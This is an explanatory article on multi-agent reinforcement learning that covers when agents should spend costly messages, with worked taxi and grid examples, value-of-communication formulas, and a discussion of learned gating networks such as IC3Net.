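# Learning when agents should communicate in multi-agent reinforcement learning

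## The decision to communicate and the concepts behind it

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots or computer programs, learn by trial and error while acting in the same environment. Each agent in a team usually sees only part of that environment, and messages can fill some of the gaps. But messages use bandwidth and time, so the team has to learn when a message is worth sending as well as how to do its job.

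*Learning to Communicate and Act using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan, 2004) studies the problem with two taxis. The taxis drive on a five-by-five grid with four stations, named Blue, Green, Red and Yellow. Passengers appear at the stations at a fixed average rate, and each wants to go to one of the other three. Neither taxi sees the other. If both are empty and a passenger is waiting at Blue, both may set off for it. The first to arrive then takes the passenger, and the second has made the trip for nothing.

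A message could prevent this, but it requires three separate decisions: when to send it, what to include, and how the receiver should respond. A taxi could report at every square, only when it picks a new destination, or never. It could send its position, its destination, or whether it has a passenger. A taxi that receives "heading for Blue" could then drive to Red or stay put. Even a well-timed message won't save a trip if its content is useless or the other taxi ignores it.

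The models also differ in what "communicate" means. In Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan's system, a taxi that chooses to communicate incurs a cost to find out what the other taxi is currently doing. In most of the models below, an agent that communicates tells the others something about itself, so the cost falls on the agent giving the information rather than the one requesting it. The two arrangements also leave different records.

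### Learning from reward with a partial view

The standard account of reinforcement learning starts with a single agent that sees everything. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, set it out in discrete time steps. At each step the agent perceives the state of the environment and chooses an action, and one step later it receives a number, the reward, along with the next state. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value* of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

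$$V^\pi(s) = E\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the value. The agent aims to find a policy that maximizes the value.

This account assumes that an agent sees the whole state, but neither taxi does. This is called *partial observability*. An agent with a partial view does better if it remembers what it has seen, so its policy maps a whole history of observations to an action. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, warns that policies based on the latest observation alone can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history. For example, a taxi that heard "heading for Blue" four steps ago needs to remember that message.

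The usual model of a team in this position is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has a set of agents, a set of states, and a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent. One function gives the probability of each next state, and another gives the probability of each agent's observations. The whole team shares a single reward. Amato points out that this shared reward makes the problem cooperative, while the local observations make its execution decentralised. A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy per agent.

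### Messages as part of the model

Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, added messages to this model, in a form they had first presented in 2003. Their version, the Dec-POMDP-Com, has two extra parts: an alphabet of messages, written $\Sigma$, and a cost for sending each of them, $C_\Sigma$. With two agents, the taxi world could fill in the whole model like this:

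| Part | Symbol | For the taxis |
|---|---|---|
| States | $S$ | Where both taxis are, who is aboard, who is waiting |
| Actions | $A_1, A_2$ | North, South, East, West, Pickup, Putdown |
| Transition probabilities | $P$ | How likely each next state is, new passengers included |
| Reward | $R$ | One score for the team |
| Observations and their probabilities | $\Omega_1, \Omega_2, O$ | What each taxi sees of its own situation and the stations |
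| Message alphabet | $\Sigma$ | Names of destinations, plus a null message |
| Message cost | $C_\Sigma$ | Say 1 for a destination, 0 for the null message |
| Horizon | $T$ | The number of steps |

In each cycle an agent acts, then observes, then sends, and the other agent receives the message at once. Every agent has two policies, one for acting and one for communicating:

$$\delta_i^A : \Omega_i^* \times \Sigma^* \to A_i \qquad\qquad \delta_i^\Sigma : \Omega_i^* \times \Sigma^* \to \Sigma$$

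The stars stand for sequences. Both policies take as input everything the agent has observed and every message it has received; the first returns an action and the second returns a message. An agent stays silent by "sending" the null message, which carries no penalty, so the communication policy determines when to send and what to send in a single choice. Many later systems separate these decisions and use a *gate* for the first. A gate is a rule, which the agent may learn, that determines at each step whether the agent sends anything.

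The message cost is the reward that the team loses each time an agent communicates. In a one-way model, every sender incurs this cost. Goldman and Zilberstein mostly study a joint exchange, in which one agent's decision to communicate makes all agents swap information, the team incurs the cost once, and every agent then knows the full state. This is a generous assumption, and a team that communicates rarely under it might need to communicate far more often if each message carried only a little information from one agent.

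Recent papers keep the basic model but change its details. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) restates the model with the same instantaneous broadcast, which is a message sent to all other agents at once. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) studies embodied agents that plan with language models. Sending a message carries no separate penalty there, but it takes time the agent could have spent on physical action, and the message arrives one step late. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026) has the same delay, but its agents can move and send a message in the same step. In the taxi example, a one-step delay can mean that "heading for Blue" arrives just after the other taxi has chosen Blue too.

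### Why not talk all the time, or never

If the taxis can send messages without penalty, they should communicate constantly. Goldman and Zilberstein make this point for agents with independent observations whose messages reveal the full state, which turns the team problem into a fully observable one. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024) describes a parallel case in which agents share all their actions and observations perfectly and without penalty. Planners can then treat the team as one agent with a partial view. This approach is still limited because, as Amato notes, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With six actions per taxi, two taxis have 36 joint actions and five have 7,776.

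Goldman and Zilberstein note that communicating over real channels uses bandwidth, risks revealing information to competitors, and requires computation to decide what to send. In a companion paper, *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011), they call constant exchange "either undesirable or impossible" in many real problems, and mention that reporting everything to one central controller can saturate the network. The number of messages also grows faster than the number of agents. If every agent messages every other agent at each step, two agents send 2 messages and ten agents send 90. In *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a review of 29 papers, Wittner (2026) finds that this overhead grows quickly enough to become a bottleneck, and that many of the messages in large teams are redundant or noise.

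The same review finds that all-to-all messaging consistently outperforms no communication. I would not rely heavily on this finding, because researchers who propose a communication method are likely to test it where communication helps. Still, small cases show why communication can help. Goldman and Zilberstein use two robots that must meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each knows only its own coordinates, and a robot that tries to move sometimes stays where it is. If there are several possible meeting places, a different one may now be better for a robot that has fallen behind. Switching is useful only if the other robot switches too, but the other robot does not know about the delay.

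Silence does not always do such damage. Goldman and Zilberstein show that when there is a single meeting place and the robots' movements and observations do not affect each other, each robot can plan its own route and the pair will still behave optimally. Agents can also learn about each other without messages. If a square holds only one robot at a time, the robot on it knows that the other is elsewhere. In the taxi world, when passengers arrive quickly, the second taxi to reach Blue may well find a new passenger there, so wasted trips are rarer and coordination matters less. Whether a message is worth sending therefore depends on the situation, and computing the best choice exactly is so hard that most research uses approximations.

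### Training together, acting apart

According to Wittner's review, the most common way for agents to learn their two policies is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, the learning system may use any information, including the full state and the other agents' policies. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations and any messages it receives.

A common way to do this uses a *critic*, a function that estimates how good a situation is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form. Each agent has a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$ that depends only on its own observation $o_i$, while the central critic $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ takes the full state and every agent's action. In a simulator, the critic can give a low score when both taxis drive to Blue. The score then changes each taxi's policy, even though neither taxi will see the other on the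 road. The agents don't use the critic after training.

The idea is older than reinforcement learning. Amato traces it to planning research and, before that, to theories of team decisions from the 1950s, and says that to his knowledge nobody has formally defined it. Goldman and Zilberstein give the practical reason for it, which is that the limits on sharing information in a cooperative team rarely apply before the agents start work. Sometimes they do, however. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) notes that the method needs central infrastructure during training, which may not be feasible in a fully distributed system or where privacy matters.

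Wittner describes a method in which agents exchange continuous signals during training, so that the receiver's errors can correct the sender, and then switch to discrete symbols after training. Nothing in this method ties a symbol to a meaning that a human would recognise. If sending the third symbol makes the other taxi avoid Blue and the reward goes up, training reinforces that use of the symbol. Two taxis that trained together share this private code, but a taxi from a different maker would not. This matters in open deployments, where agents meet others they never trained with. Wittner reports that learned protocols are often difficult to interpret, especially in the better-performing systems.

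### Options and the value of a three-step trip

So far the agents have made a fresh choice at every step. People do not plan a taxi ride that way, and an agent need not either. Sutton and colleagues introduced *options*, courses of action that last for several steps. An option has three parts:

- a start set $I$, the states in which the agent may begin it;
- an internal policy $\pi$, which chooses the actions while the option runs;
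- a termination rule $\beta$, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state the agent reaches.

For "drive to Blue", the start set could be all states in which the taxi is empty. The internal policy follows the shortest route, and $\beta$ is 1 at Blue and 0 everywhere else. A single action also counts as an option that always ends after one step. In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) use the term call-and-return for the usual way of running options, in which the agent picks an option, follows it until it terminates, and then picks again. They also note that most methods for discovering options let every option start in any state, so in practice the start set often excludes nothing.

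An agent that chooses among options makes decisions at irregular intervals. The theory for this is that of *semi-Markov* decision processes, in which an action may take a varying amount of time. If the agent starts option $o$ in state $s$ and the option lasts $k$ steps, the value of that choice is

$$Q(s,o) = E\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} + \gamma^{k} V(s_{t+k})\right]$$

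The first terms are the rewards the agent receives along the way, and the last is the value of the state it reaches, discounted by the time it took to get there.

Take a taxi three squares from Blue, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Let each square cost it 1, and let the state at the end, with a passenger waiting, be worth 20. (The numbers are invented for the example.) Then $k = 3$ and

$$Q = -1 - 0.9 - 0.81 + 0.729 \times 20 = -2.71 + 14.58 = 11.87$$

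If the trip takes a fourth step one time in five, the formula averages over the two durations. The four-step trip is worth 9.68, so the option is worth $0.8 \times 11.87 + 0.2 \times 9.68$, or about 11.43. A delay lowers the value because the extra square adds a penalty and the 20 arrives later.

Now suppose the other taxi gets there first, and an empty station is worth only 5. The same three-step trip is then worth $-2.71 + 3.65$, or 0.94. The driving is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the final term, which depends on what the other taxi did in the meantime. Sutton and colleagues wrote their equation for one agent that sees the state. A taxi with a partial view has to estimate the final term, and a message can improve that estimate.

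### A moment and a content for the message

Options might let agents communicate less often by giving them a natural time to do it. When a taxi finishes one option and is about to choose another, its own plans change and it most needs to know the other taxi's plans. Between those moments there is often little to report. If each message carries a penalty of 1, a taxi that reports at all three steps of the trip above loses 2.71 in discounted reward, which lowers its total from 11.87 to 9.16. A taxi that reports once at the start keeps 10.87. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan note more generally that high-level subtasks can take a long time, so agents that coordinate at that level need to communicate only infrequently.

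In Goldman and Zilberstein's companion paper, an option always ends with a message. When one agent sends a message, every agent's current option ends, and they all choose again with full knowledge of the state.

Options can also serve as the content of messages. At the top level of Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan's system, a taxi has six choices: fetch a passenger from one of the four stations, deliver its current passenger, or wait. The name of the chosen action is a short message that describes the taxi's next several steps, which its position would not. They argue that knowing another agent's high-level action also gives a rough idea of its state.

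There are two reasons for caution about announcing options. First, an announcement is informative only while the agent sticks to the option, and Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can do better than planned by interrupting an option when something better turns up. The more readily a taxi switches options, the less the other taxis can rely on its announcements. Second, learned options don't come with meaningful names. A human designer wrote "Fetch from Blue" into the task, but Bacon and colleagues' system learns its own options, and the designer specifies only how many there should be. In a small grid world of four rooms, the learned options tended to end near the doorways, which looks sensible, but a reader couldn't tell from the message "option 3" what that option does.

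### What an auditor would want to know

An audit is a check on the team by an outsider, perhaps a regulator or a customer who has to rely on taxis that someone else trained. The auditor would want to know when the agents send messages, what the messages mean, and whether the agents act on them.

An auditor can answer much of the first question from a log of messages, provided the log also records the steps at which nobody sent anything. If a taxi reports only when it changes its destination, the other taxi can infer from silence that the old plan still holds, and an auditor who looks only at the messages would miss this.

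To answer the second question, the auditor needs more than the log. The auditor has to compare each message with what the sender had observed and what it did next, and check whether the same symbol recurs in the same circumstances. Named options make this easier, because the auditor can check whether a taxi that announced Blue then drives to Blue.

The third question concerns the receiver as well as the sender. Suppose one taxi announces Blue and drives there, and the other goes to Red. The second taxi may have responded to the message, or it may have been going to Red anyway because Red was closer. To find out, the auditor would have to put the second taxi in the same position again and withhold the message.

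## Calculating whether a message is worth its cost

Agents that know how their world works can calculate what a message is worth before they send it. They compare the return they expect after exchanging information with the return they expect without the exchange, and subtract the message cost $C$:

$$\text{value} = E[\text{return with the exchange}] - E[\text{return without it}] - C$$

If the result is positive, the message is worth sending. *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments* applies the same idea to a single speaker, whose best message is the one that most raises its own expected utility. In *Communication in Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes*, Xuan, Lesser and Zilberstein (2000) instead have the receiving agent decide whether learning another agent's local state is worth the cost.

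The sender doesn't know what state the other agent is in, so it has to average over the possibilities. Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, write the value of communication for agent $i$ as

$$VoC = \sum_{s_j} P(s_j \mid s_j^0, t, \pi_j)\,\left[V^*(s_i,s_j) - C - V(s_i,s_j)\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is the sender's own state and $s_j$ is a state the other agent might be in. The probability depends on the other agent's state at the last exchange, $s_j^0$, the number of steps since then, $t$, and the policy it has followed, $\pi_j$. $V$ is the value of continuing with the current plans, and $V^*$ is the value of the best new plans once both agents know the full state.

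### Two agents on a line

Goldman and Zilberstein's meeting problem can be worked out by hand if the grid is reduced to a line. Two agents start four cells apart and head for the midpoint. A move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The team receives a reward of −1 for each step before the agents meet. Suppose one agent's first two moves fail, so it is still two cells from the midpoint. It can start an exchange, after which both agents know both positions and may choose a new meeting place.

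The other agent has reached the midpoint with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$, is one cell short with probability 0.32, and has not moved with probability 0.04. In the last two cases an exchange changes nothing. If the other agent has not moved, the agents are still four cells apart and the midpoint is where it was. If it is one cell short, they are three cells apart, so one still has to cover two cells and the other has to cover one.

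The exchange helps only if the other agent has arrived. Without it, the late agent has to cover both remaining cells while the other waits. One cell takes $1/0.8 = 1.25$ steps on average, so two take 2.5. With the exchange, the agents can meet in the middle, one cell from each. Write $T(1,1)$ for the expected time this takes. One step always passes. With probability 0.64 both moves succeed and the agents have met. With probability 0.32 only one succeeds, which leaves a single cell for the other agent, and with probability 0.04 nothing changes:

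$$T(1,1) = 1 + 0.32 \times 1.25 + 0.04 \times T(1,1)$$

This gives $T(1,1) = 1.4/0.96 = 1.458$. The late agent's expected gain from one exchange is therefore

$$0.64 \times (2.5 - 1.458) = 0.67 \text{ steps}$$

Now take an agent that succeeded twice and is standing at the midpoint. A new meeting place would help only if the other agent failed twice, which has probability 0.04. The gain is $0.04 \times 1.042$, or about 0.04 steps. (An agent that succeeded exactly once gains nothing, whatever the other one did.)

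Whether each agent should send then depends on the message cost. At a cost of 0.5, the late agent would gain a net 0.17 by sending, while the punctual agent would lose a net 0.46. Neither should send at a cost of 1, and both should at 0.01.

The 0.04 probability includes the 64 per cent of cases in which the agents have already met. If the punctual agent can tell that it is alone at the midpoint, the chance that the other agent failed twice rises to $0.04/0.36$, or 0.11, and the gain from sending a message rises to 0.12. If a message costs 0.1, this knowledge would be enough to change the punctual agent's decision.

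### Why exact answers are so expensive

The calculation above assumes that the agents communicate only once. An exact solution would have to choose every move and message together for all remaining steps. Goldman and Zilberstein classify such problems by difficulty. In general, finding the best joint policy for a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, a result they credit to Bernstein and colleagues. Researchers generally believe that problems in this class take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

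The difficulty comes from the size of the policies. In the general problem, an agent may need to remember everything it has observed. With two possible observations per step, there are 1,024 different sequences after ten steps, and a policy has to assign an action to each. With two actions, there are $2^{1024}$ possible assignments, a 309-digit number.

The problem becomes easier if neither agent affects the other's movements or observations, and if their observations together reveal the full state. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that an agent then needs only its current local state and the time to choose an action. With two local states, ten steps and two possible actions, a policy has 20 entries, and there are about a million policies. The problem is then NP-complete, which is still hard but much less so. Allowing messages does not change the worst-case complexity class in either setting,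 but if messages are free and reveal everything, the problem becomes P-complete, so a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the number of states.

The taxis in the previous section don't belong to the easier class because their transitions are not independent. When one taxi picks up the passenger at Blue, it changes what the other taxi will find there.

### Options that end in a message

Goldman and Zilberstein make the problem manageable by separating the decision of when to communicate from the decision of what to do between messages. Between messages, each agent follows an option, which ends if either agent sends a message, even in the middle of a task.

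The interruption is important. *Goal-oriented Dec-MDPs with Direct Communication* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) contrasts it with Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan's learned system, in which a message cannot stop a task that an agent has already begun.

Both agents know the full state whenever they choose an option, so at those moments they face the same problem as a team that sees everything, except that they choose options instead of single actions. But the number of possible options grows quickly with the number of steps, because each option is a tree that specifies what to do in every local state the agent might reach. On a grid with 100 locations and six actions per agent, one round of the search for the best pair of options could add $36^{100^{T-1}}$ candidates, where $T$ is the number of steps. For three steps, that is $36^{10{,}000}$. Goldman and Zilberstein acknowledge that this search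 is harder than the original problem, even though its answer may be worse than the true optimum.

They therefore restrict the options to local goals, such as "go to this cell". For each full state and time, the algorithm chooses a goal for each agent and a working period of $k$ steps. The agents work towards their goals for $k$ steps and then exchange information, whether or not they have arrived. The algorithm is a form of policy iteration, which means that it alternates between evaluating a plan and improving it:

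1. Start with any pair of goals and any period for each state and time.
2. Compute the value of every state under this plan, working backwards from the last step.
3. For each state and time, try every pair of goals with every period, starting from $k = 1$. If a combination beats the current value, put it into the plan.
4. Return to step 2 unless nothing has changed.

The score for a combination in step 3 is

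$$f(s,t,g_1,g_2,k) = \bar{R}(s,g_1,g_2,k) - C + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,g_1,g_2,k)\,V(s',t+k)$$

The first term is the reward that the agents expect while they work towards goals $g_1$ and $g_2$. The second is the message cost, and the third, a sum, is the expected value of the state they will be in when they exchange information. The algorithm must stop because the number of states, goals and periods is finite and the plan only improves. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states.

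A plan of this kind would be easy to audit. The agents set the time of each exchange during the previous one, so an outsider who has the plan can predict every exchange. Silence between exchanges has no hidden meaning. However, an agent in trouble has to wait until the next scheduled exchange to communicate.

Goldman and Zilberstein also give a simpler method for agents whose behaviour between messages is already fixed. An agent compares the expected cost of never communicating with the expected cost of communicating once and then never again. This is the greedy, or *myopic*, rule used in the line example. After each exchange the agents apply the rule again from the new state, so they may communicate many times, although each calculation assumes a single exchange.

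### Two machines in a factory

Goldman and Zilberstein test the algorithm with local goals in a simulated factory. One machine makes boxes of type a or b, and the other fills bags with cereal of type a or b. A product needs a box and a bag of the same type. The factory starts with eight bags of cereal b and runs for ten steps. Each machine's action lowers the reward by 1 per step and succeeds with a fixed probability, and each finished product raises the reward by 1. A goal is a production pattern, such as "two of a, then three of b", and the algorithm can choose from seven patterns.

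They averaged each score over 1,000 runs. When both machines succeed with probability 0.8, the results are:

| Message cost | Free exchange at every step | Paid exchange at every step | Algorithm with local goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −11.0 | −12.0 | −12.4 |
| 1 | −11.0 | −21.0 | −17.9 |
| 10 | −11.0 | −111.0 | −81.8 |

The algorithm beats constant communication by about 3 points when each exchange costs 1, but loses by 0.4 when each costs 0.1. With ten exchanges, the most the algorithm can save by communicating less falls from 10 points to 1. At the lower cost, it scores 1.4 points below free communication. Message costs account for at most 1 point of that gap, so the rest must come from lower production. One likely reason is that the machines keep to a pattern until the next exchange, even when another pattern has become better. The lost production is smaller than the savings on messages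 at a cost of 1, but larger at 0.1.

Some of the figures are still puzzling. The algorithm may choose a working period of one step, which amounts to constant communication, so its best plan should hardly score below constant communication at any message cost. With eight bags of cereal b in stock, the first machine could make b boxes throughout and need almost no information from the second, yet the score of −81.8 at a cost of 10 implies about seven exchanges. When both machines succeed only one time in five, the algorithm scores −17.3 at that cost and −17.0 with free communication, so in that case it barely communicates. The experiment is convincing evidence that constant communication becomes wasteful as the cost of messages rises, but weaker evidence that the algorithm found the best times to communicate.

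### Meeting on a grid

For the greedy rule, Goldman and Zilberstein return to the meeting problem on a ten-by-ten grid. They calculate a timetable in advance that lists when the agents should next exchange positions for each distance between them. If moves succeed with probability 0.4 and the agents are five cells apart, they exchange positions at step 4 when a message costs 1, and at step 9 when it costs 10. The timetable depends only on the distance at the last exchange, so an agent whose moves have failed does not communicate earlier, unlike the late agent on the line.

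A few entries are odd. Two agents one cell apart still have an exchange scheduled at a cost of 10, although if they haven't met by then, they must still be one cell apart and would learn nothing from it.

The comparison includes a rule of thumb, in which an agent starts an exchange when it enters a circle around the meeting place. The size of the circle needs tuning, and with some sizes the agents do worse than if they never communicate. These are the average scores over 1,000 runs at a message cost of 1, with the average number of exchanges in brackets and the best circle for each row:

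| Chance that a move succeeds | No messages | Free exchange at every step | Circle rule | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −104.9 | −62.9 | −65.9 (1.2) | −63.8 (6.7) |
| 0.4 | −51.5 | −37.3 | −39.6 (1.0) | −37.8 (3.9) |
| 0.6 | −33.5 | −26.4 | −28.0 (1.0) | −27.2 (2.0) |
| 0.8 | −24.3 | −20.6 | −21.1 (0) | −21.3 (1.3) |

The scores count each agent's steps separately, so the −24.3 in the bottom row means the agents are expected to meet after about 12 steps. Communication helps most when moves are unreliable, because a fixed meeting place is then most likely to turn out badly. Goldman and Zilberstein conclude that the greedy rule beats the circle rule in the first three rows and loses in the last.

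This ranking is doubtful, because the scores appear to leave out the cost of the messages. In the top row, the greedy agents made 6.7 exchanges at a cost of 1 each. If their score of −63.8 already included that cost, they would have scored about −57 without it, which is better than agents that always knew each other's position. Subtracting the message costs gives the greedy rule −70.6 and the circle rule −67.1, which reverses their order. The exchange counts are also doubtful, because in the bottom row the circle rule made no exchanges on average, yet it scored 3 points better than agents that never communicate. The table therefore supports occasional exchanges when moves are unreliable, but it does not show which rule for timing them is better.

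### Two errors in the greedy rule

The greedy rule makes the calculation possible by ignoring that the other agent may start an exchange and that a better moment to communicate may come later. Becker and colleagues examine both errors in a journal article that extends a conference paper by Becker, Lesser and Zilberstein (2005).

A couple cooking dinner illustrates the first error. Alice goes out for ingredients while Bob starts cooking. Under the greedy rule, Bob should keep phoning to ask whether the shop has everything, but he doesn't need to because Alice would call if something went wrong.

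In the paper's numerical example, two agents collect data. The first finds an A or a B with equal probability, and only it knows which. If it finds an A, the team earns 12 with the second agent's existing plan. If it finds a B, the team earns 12 if the second agent changes its plan and 2 if it doesn't. The first agent therefore values an exchange after a B at $10 - C$, where $C$ is the cost of the exchange. The second agent doesn't know what the first has found, so it values an exchange at $0.5 \times 10 - C$, or $5 - C$.

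When a message costs less than 5, the second agent always asks, even though the first would have told it about a B anyway. At a cost just below 5, the team averages about $12 - 5 = 7$. Once the cost reaches 5, the second agent stops asking and the first sends a message only after a B, which happens half the time, so the average rises to $12 - 2.5 = 9.5$. The team does better because messages cost more, which is a clear sign that the rule is wrong.

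The underlying mistake is double counting. Becker and colleagues give a case in which one agent expects to gain 2 by communicating and the other expects to gain 1, but together they lose 1 because each counted the same situation, worth 4, as a benefit of its own message. The remedy is to list every combination of the two agents' states and choose both agents' rules together. Finding the best pair of rules can take exponential time, but a simple search quickly finds a pair that neither agent can improve by changing only its own rule. If the first agent then stays silent, the second can infer that the first did not find a B.

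The second error is to send as soon as a message has positive value. To correct it, an agent also calculates the value of waiting one step:

$$VoC_{\text{delay}} = \sum_{s_i'} P(s_i' \mid s_i)\,\max\left(0,\, VoC(s_i', t+1)\right)$$

Suppose a message costs 0.65 in the example of the late agent on the line. Sending now is then worth $0.67 - 0.65$, or about 0.02. If the agent waits, its next move succeeds with probability 0.8, and a new meeting place would then no longer help. With probability 0.2 the move fails again. By then the other agent has reached the midpoint with probability 0.896, so an exchange is worth $0.896 \times 1.042 - 0.65$, or about 0.28. Waiting is therefore worth $0.2 \times 0.28$, or about 0.06. The greedy agent sends at once, but it would do better to wait and send only if its next move fails.

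Becker and colleagues combine the two corrections and look several steps ahead. They test the combined rule on two simulated rovers over six steps, and on two satellites that earn extra reward for scanning a site at the same time. In both, the greedy agents communicate too much. The corrected rule scores higher, except on the satellites when messages cost nothing or too much to be useful. Its score falls smoothly as the cost rises. For the rovers, the greedy calculation took about 11 seconds and the simplest corrected version about 50 per cent longer. *Myopic and Non-myopic Communication under Partial Observability* (2009) also reports too much communication, in a setting where agents are unsure even of their own state, and attributes this to methods that dismiss or underestimate the cost.

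Looking further ahead does not make the rule optimal, because the agents still choose their movements as if they would never communicate again. A rover won't take a route that is worthwhile only if it can coordinate later, even when it could easily send a message on the way.

### What the calculation needs

All these methods require a known model. To calculate the gain of 0.67 in the line example, the late agent had to know that moves succeed with probability 0.8, that the other agent was heading for the midpoint, and how long each possible continuation would take. If it believed that moves succeed with probability 0.9, it would estimate the gain at 0.82 and send the message at a cost of 0.75, which would actually leave the team 0.08 worse off.

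The methods also require that agents don't interfere with each other. For agents that do, Goldman and Zilberstein bound the loss. Let $\Delta$ be the most that one agent's choice of goal can add to the other's cost of reaching its own. Over $T$ steps, their algorithm with local goals loses at most $2T\Delta$ compared with the best options of that kind. They leave open how to calculate $\Delta$, and the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful when agents interfere often.

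Finally, each exchange must reveal all the agents' information at a fixed cost. Becker and colleagues note that if agents could send part of their information at a lower cost, the best policy might use these partial messages, and the agents might have to remember every message they had exchanged.

An auditor could also use the model to recalculate the value of each exchange and check whether the agents communicated when they should have.

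Agents that learn from reward start without any of this information, including the transition probabilities, and even after centralised training each one acts on its own partial view. Becker and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning does not need a complete model and can avoid the greedy assumption, but that agents that learn while they act may perform badly early on and converge on a poor solution. A learning agent could estimate the missing quantities from experience. But the other agent is learning too, so the policy $\pi_j$ in the formula keeps changing, and a message worth sending early in training may not be worth sending later.

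## Training a gate that decides at every step

An agent without a model of its world cannot calculate the value of a message in advance, but it can try sending and staying silent many times each, then favour whichever tends to bring more reward. Several of the gates below learn this way, and they build on a system that has no gate.

### From constant averaging to a gate

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced CommNet, in which every agent transmits at every step. Each agent runs a neural network with a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that summarises what the agent has taken in. Agent $j$ receives the average of the other agents' hidden states:

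$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'}$$

Here $J$ is the number of agents. Averaging is smooth, so a small change in one agent's hidden state makes a small change in what the others receive. Backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks, can therefore trace a receiver's error back to the sender's network and adjust that network to reduce it, so nobody has to design the messages.

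Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested CommNet on a simulated road junction with up to ten cars. A car sees only the cells next to it, and at each step it either moves forward or brakes. A run of 40 steps fails if any two cars collide. With the best type of network, 1.6 per cent of runs failed when the cars communicated, against 9.4 per cent when they did not. On a harder map with four connected junctions, the gap was much less clear: 22.5 per cent failed with communication and 26.9 per cent without, each with a spread of about 6 points.

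Averaging dilutes important information in larger teams. If one of ten agents has found something important, its hidden state makes up only a ninth of what each of the others receives. Every agent also transmits at every step. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that many of the vectors the cars transmitted were close to zero, which suggests that the cars often had nothing they needed to share, but a vector of zeros takes as much bandwidth as any other.

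Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, added a gate. In their system, IC3Net, each agent goes through the same cycle at every step:

1. A small gate network reads the agent's hidden state and gives a probability of sending. The agent draws its gate for the next step from this, $g_j^{t+1} = 1$ for sending and 0 for silence.
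2. The agent adds what it received to its new observation and updates its hidden state.
3. Each agent receives the gated average of the other agents' updated hidden states, $c_j = C \sum_{k \neq j} g_k h_k \,/\, (J-1)$, where $C$ is a learned matrix.
4. The agent chooses its action from its hidden state.

An agent with a closed gate adds nothing to the sum, but the divisor stays the same. If only one of ten agents speaks, the others still receive its hidden state divided by nine, but without eight other hidden states mixed in.

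All agents share one set of network weights. IC3Net trains each agent on its own reward, whereas CommNet trains every agent on the team's average reward. Individual rewards make it easier to determine whether an agent's actions helped, and they also allow the method to work for agents that compete.

### Why the gradient is noisy

Backpropagation cannot train the gate in the same way as the messages. The gate is either 0 or 1, and a small change in the network usually leaves it where it was, so there is no slope to follow. Singh and colleagues use a policy-gradient method called REINFORCE instead. The agent draws a choice at random, waits to see what reward follows, and changes its network in the direction

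$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(g_t \mid h_t)\,(R_t - b_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $R_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards and $b_t$ is the return the agent expected. If the return is better than expected, whatever the gate did becomes more likely. The trouble is that $R_t$ also depends on everything else that happened.

Suppose a single number controls a gate that currently opens half the time, so the update is $(g - 0.5)(R - b)$. In this invented example, opening the gate adds 0.5 to the return, and everything else gives the return a standard deviation of 5. The average update is then 0.125 in the right direction, but a single update has a standard deviation of 2.5. After 400 episodes, the standard error of the average is still as large as the average update itself, and halving that error takes 1,600 episodes in total. This example covers only one gate decision,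 whereas a team of ten agents makes up to 800 in an episode of 80 steps.

Individual rewards make the problem worse for the gate, even if they help with movement. A message mostly benefits the agents that receive it. If the sender's reward doesn't depend on the receivers' rewards, the sender gets little or no credit for a useful message, and its gate's training signal is almost all noise.

### When IC3Net's agents fall silent

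Singh and colleagues' main test is a game in which predators with a short range of vision search a grid for a stationary prey. Each predator loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey and earns a reward for every step after that. This reward grows with the number of predators on the prey in the cooperative version, shrinks with it in the competitive version, and doesn't depend on the other predators in the "mixed" version.

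Competing predators communicated while searching for the prey and stopped once they reached it. When Singh and colleagues also trained the prey and let it communicate, it learned to stay silent, because it earned reward only until a predator reached it.

In the cooperative version, however, the predators communicated almost all the time. This behavior fits the rewards, which included no penalty for sending messages. Singh and colleagues suggest fixing the gate open in cooperative tasks, because training it only slows learning.

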